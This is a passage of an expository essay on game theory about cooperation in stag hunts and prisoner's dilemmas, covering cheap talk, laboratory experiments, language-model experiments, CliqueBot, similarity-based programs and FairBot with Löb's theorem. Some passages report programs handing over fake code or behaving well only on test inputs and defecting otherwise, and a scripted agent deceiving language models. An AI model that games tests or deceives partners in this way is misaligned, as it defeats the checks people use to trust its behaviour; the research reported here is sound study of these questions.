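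This still doesn't guarantee a stag. Her partner will hunt stag only if he is more than 3/4 sure that she will either look or hunt stag anyway. If he expects her to take a hare without looking, he takes one too. If she is certain of that, she would learn nothing by looking, so she has no reason to. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that every pure equilibrium of the original game survives unless the cost of simulation is negative. If somebody paid her to look, she would always do so. Her partner would then effectively move first, and the equilibrium in which both hunt hare would disappear.

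In other games, simulation can make both players worse off. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could earn 100 each from a joint business. One of them would then protect his share with a four-letter password. The other normally wouldn't try to guess it, because a wrong guess would send her to jail. But if she could simulate his choice of password, she could steal the money, so he would refuse to start the business with her.

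Being able to simulate the other player can even hurt the player who has that option, and only that player, since it may let the other player commit to a move that suits himself better. This doesn't happen in the stag hunt, because both players like the same outcome best.

These results assume that the simulation is accurate and that a program can't distinguish a test from the real game. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a player might also hand over fake code or change the program after sharing it. If a player can still change the code, sharing it amounts to making a promise.

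### What a promise is worth

Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they cost nothing to send and don't bind the sender. In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that cheap talk shouldn't help in some stag hunts. His example has R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0, and Charness later tested it in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000).

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
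| **Hunt hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A player should hunt stag here only if she is more than 7/8 sure that her partner will. Suppose she isn't that sure and has decided to hunt hare. She will get 8 if he hunts stag and 7 if he doesn't, so she wants him to hunt stag and promises to do the same, just as she would if she meant it. Her partner can work this out, so he learns nothing from her promise. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

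The argument depends on T being larger than P. In the standard stag hunt, where the two are equal, a hare hunter has nothing to gain by lying, so a small preference for honesty is enough to keep her truthful. If T is smaller than P, she does better when the other player also hunts hare, so she gains by telling the truth.

Joseph Farrell, another economist, had defended cheap talk on different grounds. If a hunter promises to hunt stag and her partner believes her, he will hunt stag, and she then does best to keep her promise. Economists call such a message self-committing. Aumann objected that the promise isn't also "self-signaling". A message is self-signaling if the sender would want her partner to believe it only if it was true. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma has neither property.

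| Game | T, R, P, S | If he believes her promise to cooperate, does she want to keep it? | If she plans to defect, does she want him to believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 2, 0 | No | Yes |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 8, 9, 7, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Standard stag hunt | 3, 4, 3, 0 | Yes | Makes no difference |
| Stag hunt with helpful hare hunters | 2, 4, 3, 0 | Yes | No |

Farrell found Aumann's argument compelling if the sender has already chosen her move when she speaks, but much less clear if she chooses afterward. A sender who hasn't chosen yet can consider what to do if her partner believes her, and in that case she does better to hunt stag, which gets her 9 instead of 8.

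Ellingsen and Östling turn this into a model in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. The simplest players choose at random but announce their choice truthfully. A player who thinks one step ahead assumes that her partner is one of these simplest players, so she believes any message she receives and makes the best reply. As a sender, she expects her partner to ignore her message and choose at random. Hunting hare in Aumann's game then earns her 7.5 on average, and hunting stag 4.5, so she says "hare" and hunts hare. A player who thinks two steps ahead expects her partner to believe her, so she says "stag" and hunts stag. If both players think at least two steps ahead, they get the stag even though Aumann's argument applies. Ellingsen and Östling assume that players tell the truth when lying gains them nothing.

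Players who can read each other's code don't have to rely on promises, as long as the code they read is the code that will run. In Aumann's game, a player who wants to take a hare while her partner chases the stag can say "stag" and hunt hare. She can't do the same with a program, because the program he reads also chooses her move. If she submits always-hare, he sees it and hunts hare too, so she gets 7. If she submits always-stag, he joins her and she gets 9. In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to cooperate in this way doesn't help her, because her partner would be certain that CooperateBot will cooperate and would still defect.

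The background paper for the 2005 economics Nobel Prize, which Aumann shared with Thomas Schelling, makes a similar point about bargaining. A commitment works if it is irreversible or carries a heavy penalty for reversal, but one with only a light penalty won't win large concessions. The paper adds that if both sides make incompatible, irreversible commitments, the result may be a harmful disagreement. Two players would have the same problem if one irrevocably submitted always-stag, the other irrevocably submitted always-hare, and neither program could read the other.

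### Messages between people

In experiments on the stag hunt, people who can't communicate often end up hunting hare. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three games in which hunting stag was the better choice only if a player was more than 80% sure her partner would do the same. The games differed in how much she lost by making the worse choice when her confidence was above or below 80%. Groups were more likely to settle on hare when this loss was larger, which makes sense if people pay more attention to larger losses.

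Hare's payoff was also much steadier in the game with the largest penalty, where it paid 35 or 40, than in the game with the smallest, where it paid 42 or 12. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates the two effects. When the researchers increased the penalty but kept the range of one choice's payoffs the same relative to the other's, people's choices didn't change. When they changed the relative ranges but kept the penalty the same, the share of people hunting hare changed sharply. The steadiness of hare's payoff therefore seems to be a better explanation than the size of the penalty.

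Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested whether messages help players coordinate. Their stag hunt paid 1,000 for a shared stag, 800 for a hare whatever the partner did, and 0 for hunting stag alone. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players hunted stag 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could announce a move, and 90% when both could.

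One-way messages may have helped less because they reassure only one side. The receiver hears that her partner plans to hunt stag, but the sender hears nothing back and has to trust that she believed him. With two-way messages, each player hears from the other. But in other games that Cooper and colleagues tested, which included an additional cooperative strategy, two-way messages didn't always reduce failures to coordinate.

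A hare hunter in this game had no reason to mislead anybody, since T and P were both 800. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) therefore compared it with a version in which T was 900 and P was 700. Each of their 160 participants in Manchester played one of the two games for ten rounds, with a different partner each round. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer.

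Without messages, the two versions produced similar results, and pairs rarely got the stag. With messages, people promised to hunt stag more than 80% of the time in both versions. When both players had promised, both kept their word in 137 of 148 cases (93%) in the original game, but in only 32 of 130 (25%) in the new one, as one would expect from Aumann's argument. The new payoffs also raised the confidence a hunter needed from 80% to 87.5%, which could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

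Even in the version with T = 900, messages raised the share of people hunting stag from 19% to 42%. But more people also hunted stag alone, because some believed promises that their partners didn't keep. The two players made different moves 47% of the time with messages, compared with 27% without.

Clark and colleagues also tried a version with T = 700 and P = 900, in which a hare hunter had a reason to be honest. People mostly kept their agreements, but only about half proposed hunting stag, and the groups settled on hare. With 900 available from hunting hare together, many people apparently didn't think another 100 was worth risking everything. Truthful messages can help two hunters agree on hare as well as on stag.

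Charness got much better results with one-way messages. The experiment had 252 participants in Barcelona, most of them students, who played ten rounds with changing partners. The sender marked a slip of paper reading "I intend to play" with one of the two moves, and then both players chose. The payoffs were R = 90, T = 80 and P = 70, with S at 50, 10 or 0. A hunter therefore needed to be 2/3, 6/7 or 7/8 sure of her partner. (Charness gives the middle figure as 5/6, but the payoffs make it 6/7.)

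Aumann's argument applied in all three versions, yet 95% of senders promised to hunt stag, and 94% of those who promised kept their word. Both players hunted stag in 86% of all rounds with messages, compared with 16% without them. Changing the payoff for hunting stag alone hardly affected the results.

Charness then tested Farrell's point about timing by having senders choose their move before writing the message. Receivers knew this but still couldn't see the move. The share of rounds in which both hunted stag fell to 38%. Two of the six groups hunted stag almost all the time, two quickly turned to hare, and two remained mixed. A program's move is also settled before the other side learns anything about it, but the other side can read the code that will produce the move instead of having to trust a message, as these receivers did.

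In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 120, R = 90, P = 70 and S = 10, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only 7 of the 71 who promised did so. Receivers rarely believed them, and both players cooperated in 2% of rounds. Charness takes this to show that people didn't feel bound by their messages. Senders in the stag hunts may still have had a mild dislike of lying. In those games, a sender who planned to hunt hare could gain at most 10 by persuading her partner to hunt stag, whereas a defector in the prisoner's dilemma could gain 50 by persuading hers to cooperate. A dislike of lying just strong enough to outweigh a gain of 20 would therefore keep the hare hunter honest but wouldn't stop the defector.

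This also limits what the experiments can show about a true stag hunt, because the payoff tables list money but not any discomfort players feel about breaking a promise. If that discomfort is large enough, the players' full payoffs aren't the ones Aumann was writing about.

| Experiment | T, R, P, S | Both hunt stag: no messages | One-way messages | Two-way messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, last 11 rounds | 800, 1000, 800, 0 | 0% | 53% | 90% |
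| Clark and colleagues | 800, 1000, 800, 0 | 2% | Not tested | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | 900, 1000, 700, 0 | 5.5% | Not tested | 18.5% |
| Charness, three versions together | 80, 90, 70 and 50, 10 or 0 | 16% | 86% | Not tested |
| Charness, repeating Cooper's game | 800, 1000, 800, 0 | Not tested | 72% | Not tested |
| Charness, repeating Clark's game | 900, 1000, 700, 0 | Not tested | 84% | Not tested |

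The 18.5% in Manchester and the 84% in Barcelona came from games with the same payoffs. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that people may take a handwritten message more seriously than one on a screen, or that the two groups may have had different expectations about other people. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. Promises can help in a stag hunt like Aumann's, but the payoffs alone don't determine how much.

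### Messages between language models

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four language models play a stag hunt. All four got 10 points if they all hunted stag. Otherwise, each stag hunter got 0. A hare hunter always got 3. The models were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. Without messages, they hunted stag 0% of the time. When each could first send one word to the group, they hunted stag 96.7% of the time, and the word was usually "stag".

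These payoffs are more favorable to cooperation than those in the human experiments. Hunting stag is the better choice if the probability that all three others will do so is above 30%, or about 67% for each one if they choose independently. The complete failure without messages is therefore more surprising than the success with them. Groups made up of two pairs of related models did better, hunting stag 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them.

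Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a ten-round game about contributing to a common fund, in which players could pay to punish each other. When the fund multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result among the four players, each token returned 0.4 to the player who gave it. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens because others exploited and punished players who signaled cooperation. When the fund multiplied contributions by 4, each player got back everything she gave and gained nothing by holding back. Messages then raised contributions from 55% to 100%.

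El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, returned to the stag hunt with the same four models, using 20 groups that each played five rounds. With honest messages, all four models hunted stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then replaced one model in each group with a script that always said "stag" and always hunted hare. The stag hunt could no longer succeed, but the other models could still protect themselves by hunting hare. They chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second, and 50% on average over all five.

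Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, and models of this type earned 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama often kept hunting stag, and models of their type earned 0.45. In one fifth round, Qwen wrote that a player had repeatedly broken its word, but that the group's cooperative messages might still be a sign of growing trust. El Mir and colleagues consider this a security risk, because a model that keeps cooperating is easy to exploit.

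However, the experiment doesn't test Aumann's argument. A hare was worth 3 points whatever the others did, so the script gained nothing by deceiving them. A version that hunted hare only half the time earned 2.64 points a round, slightly more than the models it deceived but less than the 3 points it would have earned by always hunting hare. A test of Aumann's argument would need to make hares more valuable when others hunt stag, and let the models decide whether to lie.

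El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each model could see. When they told each model that it could see only its two neighbors' messages, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When they hid the same messages without telling the models, all four did so in 100% of rounds. They conclude that the models stopped cooperating because of their reasoning about what they couldn't see, rather than the missing information itself.

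The prompts differed in other ways that could also explain the result. Models that knew about the limits were told to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The other prompt didn't give the number of players, and it left out the past moves of players whose messages were hidden. The wording of the prompts seems to have mattered even when every model could see every message, since all four then hunted stag in 70% of rounds with the first prompt and 100% with the second.

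## Identical programs, and programs only partly visible

A program can cooperate only with exact copies of itself by checking whether its partner's code matches its own, without having to understand that code. Tennenholtz's one-line program does this. According to Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, McAfee, Howard and the economist Ariel Rubinstein had all described the program before Tennenholtz did. Duclaux and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

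The table shows what a player earns if CliqueBot is one of three programs that she and her partner can submit.

| She submits | Prisoner's dilemma: he submits CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | Stag hunt: he submits always-stag | Always-hare | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot / always-stag** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot / always-hare** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
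| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In both games, CliqueBot earns at least as much as the program that always defects, and more when it meets a copy of itself. If these are the only programs, a player takes no risk by submitting CliqueBot instead of DefectBot or always-hare. Submitting always-stag is riskier, because it earns 4 against another always-stag and nothing against CliqueBot or always-hare.

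### Which cooperating pairs are equilibria

Suppose two programs cooperate with each other, so that each player gets R. The pair is a program equilibrium if neither player can get more than R by submitting a different program.

In a stag hunt, R is the highest payoff in the table, so a player who gets R can't do better by switching programs. Every pair of programs that leads both players to hunt stag is therefore a program equilibrium, regardless of how the programs choose their moves. This includes two copies of always-stag.

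In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the only payoff higher than R, so a player in a cooperating pair gains by switching programs only if her new program defects and her partner's program still cooperates. A cooperating pair is therefore an equilibrium only if no available program can exploit either member. Two copies of CliqueBot meet this condition, but a pair that includes CooperateBot fails it whenever DefectBot is available.

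Whether a pair of programs is an equilibrium can depend on which other programs the players are allowed to submit. For example, a program could defect if the other program's text is exactly DefectBot's and cooperate otherwise. If the only alternatives are CooperateBot and DefectBot, two copies of this program are an equilibrium. But if a player can also submit DefectBot with an extra blank line, the text no longer matches, so the other player's program cooperates and she gets 5. Allowing more programs can destroy a cooperative equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but never in the stag hunt.

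### One changed comment

If one player adds a comment (a note for human readers that the computer skips) to CliqueBot and the other doesn't, the two texts differ, so both programs defect. The players get 2 each in the prisoner's dilemma instead of 3, or 3 each in the stag hunt instead of 4. An extra space or a renamed variable would have the same effect. Two programmers who think of CliqueBot independently will almost certainly write it differently, so their programs will defect against each other.

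Two CliqueBots with different texts aren't an equilibrium in either game, since either player would do better by copying the other's text exactly. But the players submit their programs at the same time, so they have to agree beforehand on which text to use. If there are two equally good versions and each player picks one at random, they match only half the time. CliqueBot replaces the conflict of interest in the prisoner's dilemma with this problem of agreeing on a text. Programs that search for proofs about each other, such as DupocBot, can cooperate even when their texts differ.

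### Replicas

Suppose the players can't read each other's code, but each knows that the other is a replica who thinks the same way and so will probably make the same move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a controversial argument that each should therefore cooperate, even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the replicas are certain to make the same move, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both.

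The argument can also work if he is only likely to make the same move. Let c be the probability that he does so, whichever move she chooses. She can then expect cR + (1 − c)S from cooperating and cP + (1 − c)T from defecting. Cooperating is better when

c > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

Suppose a player in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0 thinks the other player will make the same choice as she does with probability c. Her expected payoff is 3c if she cooperates and 5 − 3c if she defects, so she should cooperate if c is above 5/6.

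Evidential reasoning treats a person's own choice as evidence about what her replica will do. Causal reasoning counts only what her choice can bring about. Her replica is in another cell, where her move can't affect his, so she gets 2 more by defecting, however likely he is to cooperate. A causal reasoner therefore defects even against an exact replica, who does the same, and they get 2 each.

The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, where a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding a thousand dollars. The opaque box holds a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. Evidential reasoners take only the opaque box, while causal reasoners take both, because the million is already there or not and taking both yields an extra thousand dollars either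 way.

A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0 has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with smaller prizes. Each player can cooperate, which puts 3 in the other's opaque box, or defect, which takes 2 from her own transparent one. With Newcomb's original sums, an evidential reasoner takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In the dilemma, the threshold rises to 5/6 because the large prize is only one and a half times the small one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have argued that the two puzzles are significantly different.

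In the standard stag hunt, an evidential reasoner hunts stag when 4c is greater than 3, or c is above 3/4. A causal reasoner hunts stag when she is more than 3/4 sure that her partner will. The thresholds are equal here because a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, but they can differ in other stag hunts.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Evidential: chance of the same move must exceed | Causal: chance that the other cooperates must exceed |
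|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 5/6 | No chance is enough |
| Standard stag hunt | 3, 4, 3, 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Stag hunt with competing hare hunters | 3, 4, 2, 0 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 8, 9, 7, 0 | 4/5 | 7/8 |

Evidential and causal reasoners can still disagree about a stag hunt, but then they disagree about what to expect. If the partner is an exact replica, an evidential reasoner compares 4 for a shared stag with 3 for a hare and hunts stag. A causal reasoner knows that her replica will do whatever she does, but this doesn't tell her which move that will be. Whichever move she expects to make, she should expect him to make it too, and that move is then her best one, so causal reasoning allows either choice.

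In the prisoner's dilemma, a causal reasoner can't settle on cooperating in this way. If she notices that she is about to cooperate, she concludes that her replica will too, and then she would rather defect.

Psychologists have found that real twins cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma more often than strangers do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no suggestion that they do so because of evidential reasoning. Philosophers still disagree about whether such reasoning is right.

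Players who submit programs don't have to settle the question. A causal reasoner can accept submitting CliqueBot, because the program she submits affects her partner's move when his program reads it. Oesterheld and colleagues analyze similar programs from the point of view of the people who submit them, who are playing an ordinary game.

### When a program receives only a belief

So far, each program has had access to either all of the other's code or none of it. Duclaux and colleagues model the cases in between. In their model, each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its text. The belief lists the programs the other player might have submitted, with a probability for each. For example, it might assign probability 0.7 to CliqueBot and 0.3 to DefectBot. A fixed rule maps each program a player might submit to the belief the other player's program receives. The code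 is fully visible if the rule assigns probability 1 to the program actually submitted. Nothing is visible if the rule produces the same belief whatever a player submits.

Suppose a player can replace any program she might submit with one that makes whichever move she wants, without changing what the other player believes about her program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

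To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but one player's move isn't a best reply to the other's. She could submit a lookalike that makes a best reply. The other program would receive the same belief as before and make the same move, so she would gain by switching, which can't happen in an equilibrium. Each player must therefore already be making a best reply. Conversely, every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, for the same reason as when the code is fully visible.

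In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium. If two programs cooperated, either player could submit a lookalike that defects and get 5 instead of 3. In the stag hunt, a player whose lookalike hunted hare would get 3 instead of 4, so she has no reason to submit one. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together both remain equilibria.

Cooperation is impossible in a pure equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma even if only one player can hide her changes. By the same argument, her move has to be a best reply, so she defects. Her partner would get 0 by cooperating with her and at least 2 by submitting DefectBot, so he doesn't cooperate either.

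Testing a program may not prevent deception. If each side sees only how the other's program behaves on a fixed list of test inputs, a player can write a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects on all others.

But cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't require full visibility either, as long as each program can tell whether the other is a copy of itself. Suppose a program produces a belief that no other program produces, and cooperates only when it receives that same belief about its opponent. Two copies of this program cooperate. If one player submits a different program, it produces a different belief, so the other player's program defects.

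### How much visibility cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues measured how cooperation changes with visibility in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. The players could choose among eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot. Each program worked out which of the opponents on its list it would cooperate with. It then cooperated if those opponents had a total probability of at least some fixed level, which the researchers call its caution. At a caution of 0.8, for example, the total had to be at least 80%.

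The beliefs gave more probability to programs that resembled the one submitted. In one version, two programs counted as similar if they made the same moves against most of the eight opponents, and in the other, if a few edits would turn one program's code into the other's. Visibility was the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a belief removed, from 0 to 1. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a visibility of 2/3 leaves one question's worth of uncertainty on average.

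At each level of caution, the researchers looked for the lowest visibility at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Visibility needed: beliefs based on behavior | Visibility needed: beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs needed more visibility to cooperate, and programs that insisted on certainty needed to identify their opponent exactly. Cooperation became possible abruptly as visibility increased. With beliefs based on behavior and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a visibility of 0.47, but full cooperation became possible at 0.48.

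Mutual defection also remained an equilibrium at every level, so the researchers simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where four of the programs kept displacing one another and players cooperated about 20% of the time.

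A drawback of a caution below 1 is that a program may cooperate with a defector it has mistaken for something else. The version of DupocBot that works from beliefs can be exploited in this way, although DupocBot cannot be exploited when it sees the exact code.

The exact thresholds depend on which eight programs are included. They also depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs, because the answer affects how some of the programs behave toward each other. The table assumes one answer. Under the other, full cooperation still appears at high visibility, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in some separate ranges of low visibility.

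Duclaux and colleagues didn't repeat the measurements for the stag hunt. In that game, full cooperation would be an equilibrium even at zero visibility, since both players could submit programs that always hunt stag. Visibility might still affect how often populations end up hunting stag rather than hare.

### Cooperating with similar programs

In Oesterheld and colleagues' setup, each program receives only a single number, which measures how different the two programs are. They imagine that a trusted third party might supply it. A player can then submit a program that cooperates if the number is at or below some threshold and defects otherwise. Unlike CliqueBot, such a program can cooperate with one that differs slightly from it.

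In the main example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 3, so that T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and her program cooperates if the number it receives is not above that threshold. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so neither number is ever above 1 and both programs always cooperate.

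Suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.9 to exploit this. The gap is now 0.1, so both programs receive numbers between 0.1 and 1.1. Her program defects when its number is above 0.9, which happens 20% of the time and raises her average payoff by 0.2. But her partner's program defects when its number is above 1, which happens 10% of the time and lowers her average payoff by 0.3. The change therefore leaves her 0.1 worse off on average, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the original pair of thresholds is an equilibrium.

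The arrangement works because cooperation gives the partner at least twice what the cooperator gives up. In the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, a player who cooperates gives up 2 and the partner gains only 3. A player who lowered the threshold to 0.9 would save 0.4 and lose only 0.3, so the players would start to undercut each other.

A different measure of similarity could still support cooperation in that game. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some measure can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure against a partner trying to minimize her payoff. The measure in their proof is 0 if both players submit the intended programs and 1 otherwise, and a program that receives a 1 punishes the other player. This works like CliqueBot, except that the programs don't make the comparison themselves.

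The theorem also allows lopsided outcomes. In the 5, 3, 2, 0 dilemma, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates two-thirds of the time. The first would average 2, the same as under mutual defection, and the second about 3.67.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that more natural measures avoid this in games where each move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. The measure has to treat the players alike, give its lowest values to copies, and reveal little about programs that are very different. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every other equilibrium gives them equal payoffs. The result applies to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, but not to any stag hunt, because the value of hunting stag depends on whether the partner does too.

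Cooperation is already an equilibrium in a stag hunt without similarity, and similarity can add worse equilibria. Suppose the standard hunters can choose only thresholds, with the same random errors as before. If both choose 0.9, each hunts stag 90% of the time and averages 3.54. A hunter who raises her threshold loses because her partner then hunts stag less often, and one who lowers it also loses. Neither will therefore change her threshold alone, although both would get 4 with thresholds of 1.

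Finding a cooperative equilibrium can also be difficult. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of −1 for full cooperation and −5 for full defection. The networks took turns learning the best reply to each other. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, they ended up at or near mutual defection. A network that cooperates only with similar networks is a best reply to another of the same kind, but defecting is better against almost anything else, so neither network had a reason to change first.

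Next, the researchers pretrained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of pretraining but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. In the end, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77.

### Telling language models how similar they are

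*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, chosen partly for their low cost. Each model was told that the other player's decision-making was a given percentage similar to its own, and that both players were trying to maximize their own points. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero as the score rose further.

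The models' written reasoning included both sides of the philosophers' dispute. Some treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated which move would earn more. Others argued that two similar players would both see that defection is dominant, so both would defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned this way in one game with a score of 100%.

Kundu and colleagues turn the first kind of reasoning into a theory. A player who considers changing her move assumes that her partner will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep his current move. This probability differs from c, the chance that both make the same move. In the 5, 3, 2, 0 dilemma, mutual cooperation is stable if b is at least 2/3, whereas c must be at least 5/6. The two figures agree if a partner who doesn't follow her is equally likely to make either move, because he then matches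 her with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

In the standard stag hunt, hunting stag together is stable at every value of b, because no player can earn more than 4. Hunting hare together is stable only if b is at most 3/4. Above that, a hunter who switches to stag can expect a higher payoff, because the other hunter is likely enough to hunt stag too. Similarity therefore makes cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma and removes the worse equilibrium in the stag hunt.

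In theory, the threshold for the models' own dilemma is b = 1/2, somewhat below the scores at which most of them cooperated fully. When the researchers made cooperation more valuable to the partner, the threshold fell to 20% or 10%, and three of the five models tested cooperated almost fully once scores reached 10% to 30%.

Five models also played a stag hunt. They often hunted stag even without a similarity score, so the main effect of the scores was that low ones made them hunt stag less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted stag less often at any score below 80% than with no score, though still at least half the time.

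The researchers made up the scores in these tests, but they also tried scores from comparing models' answers to real questionnaires. In the prisoner's dilemma, scores based on moral choices or personality questions recovered about 72% of what the models could gain by cooperating instead of defecting. Scores based on a very hard exam recovered only about 2%, because the models' answers agreed too rarely. For comparison, Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that contracts in which models agree to pay each other recovered 80% across four games.

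The source of a score had surprisingly little effect on how the models responded to it. In one test, the researchers told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which can't predict what anyone will do in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as the score rose. These scores had little effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 except at 100%, when one of them cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people were more willing to help a stranger who shared their birthday.

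## Programs that search for proofs about each other

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so adding a comment to one copy can end the cooperation. A more flexible program would work out what the other program will do. It could run the other program, but if each program runs the other, neither may ever finish. It could instead look for a proof of what the other program will do. Such a proof can sometimes be found without running the program, just as a mathematician can prove that a rule holds for every whole number without trying them all.

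Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the simplest program of this kind FairBot. It has one rule:

*If there is a proof that the other program cooperates with me, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

The proofs start from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. Any program's text can be encoded as a number, so a claim about what the program does can be stated as a claim about numbers.

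A proof system is sound if every statement it proves is true. If Peano arithmetic is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because it is easy to prove that CooperateBot cooperates. It defects against DefectBot, because the claim that DefectBot cooperates is false and so has no proof.

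A FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other program does. When there is a limit on the length of proofs, two FairBots cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. This is hard to predict because a proof about one would seem to need a proof about the other, which would need a proof about the first, and so on forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe asking about 100 computer science students and faculty members what such programs would do. Around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

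### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □X mean "there is a proof of X", and read the arrow as "if ... then". Löb's theorem is:

If there is a proof of □X → X, then there is a proof of X.

In other words, suppose someone can prove that X would be true if it had a proof. Then X does have a proof.

Surely any statement with a proof is true, but Löb's theorem means that arithmetic can't prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" (□X → X) when X is false. For example, let X be "0 = 1". Then □X → X amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof, or that arithmetic is consistent. If arithmetic could prove that claim, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent arithmetic therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

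Suppose two players each submit a FairBot. Let A be the statement "her program cooperates with his" and B the statement "his program cooperates with hers".

1. Her program cooperates if there is a proof that his does, so □B → A.
2. His program cooperates if there is a proof that hers does, so □A → B.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
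4. Together, these steps give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the programs' rules and ordinary logic, so they form a proof in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof of "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore has the proof it needs, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

The same reasoning doesn't show that two FairBots defect. It would need a proof that they defect if their defection is provable. But FairBot defects only when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation only if arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

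Because the argument depends on the programs' rules and not their texts, the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different sets of axioms, if the sets have enough in common.

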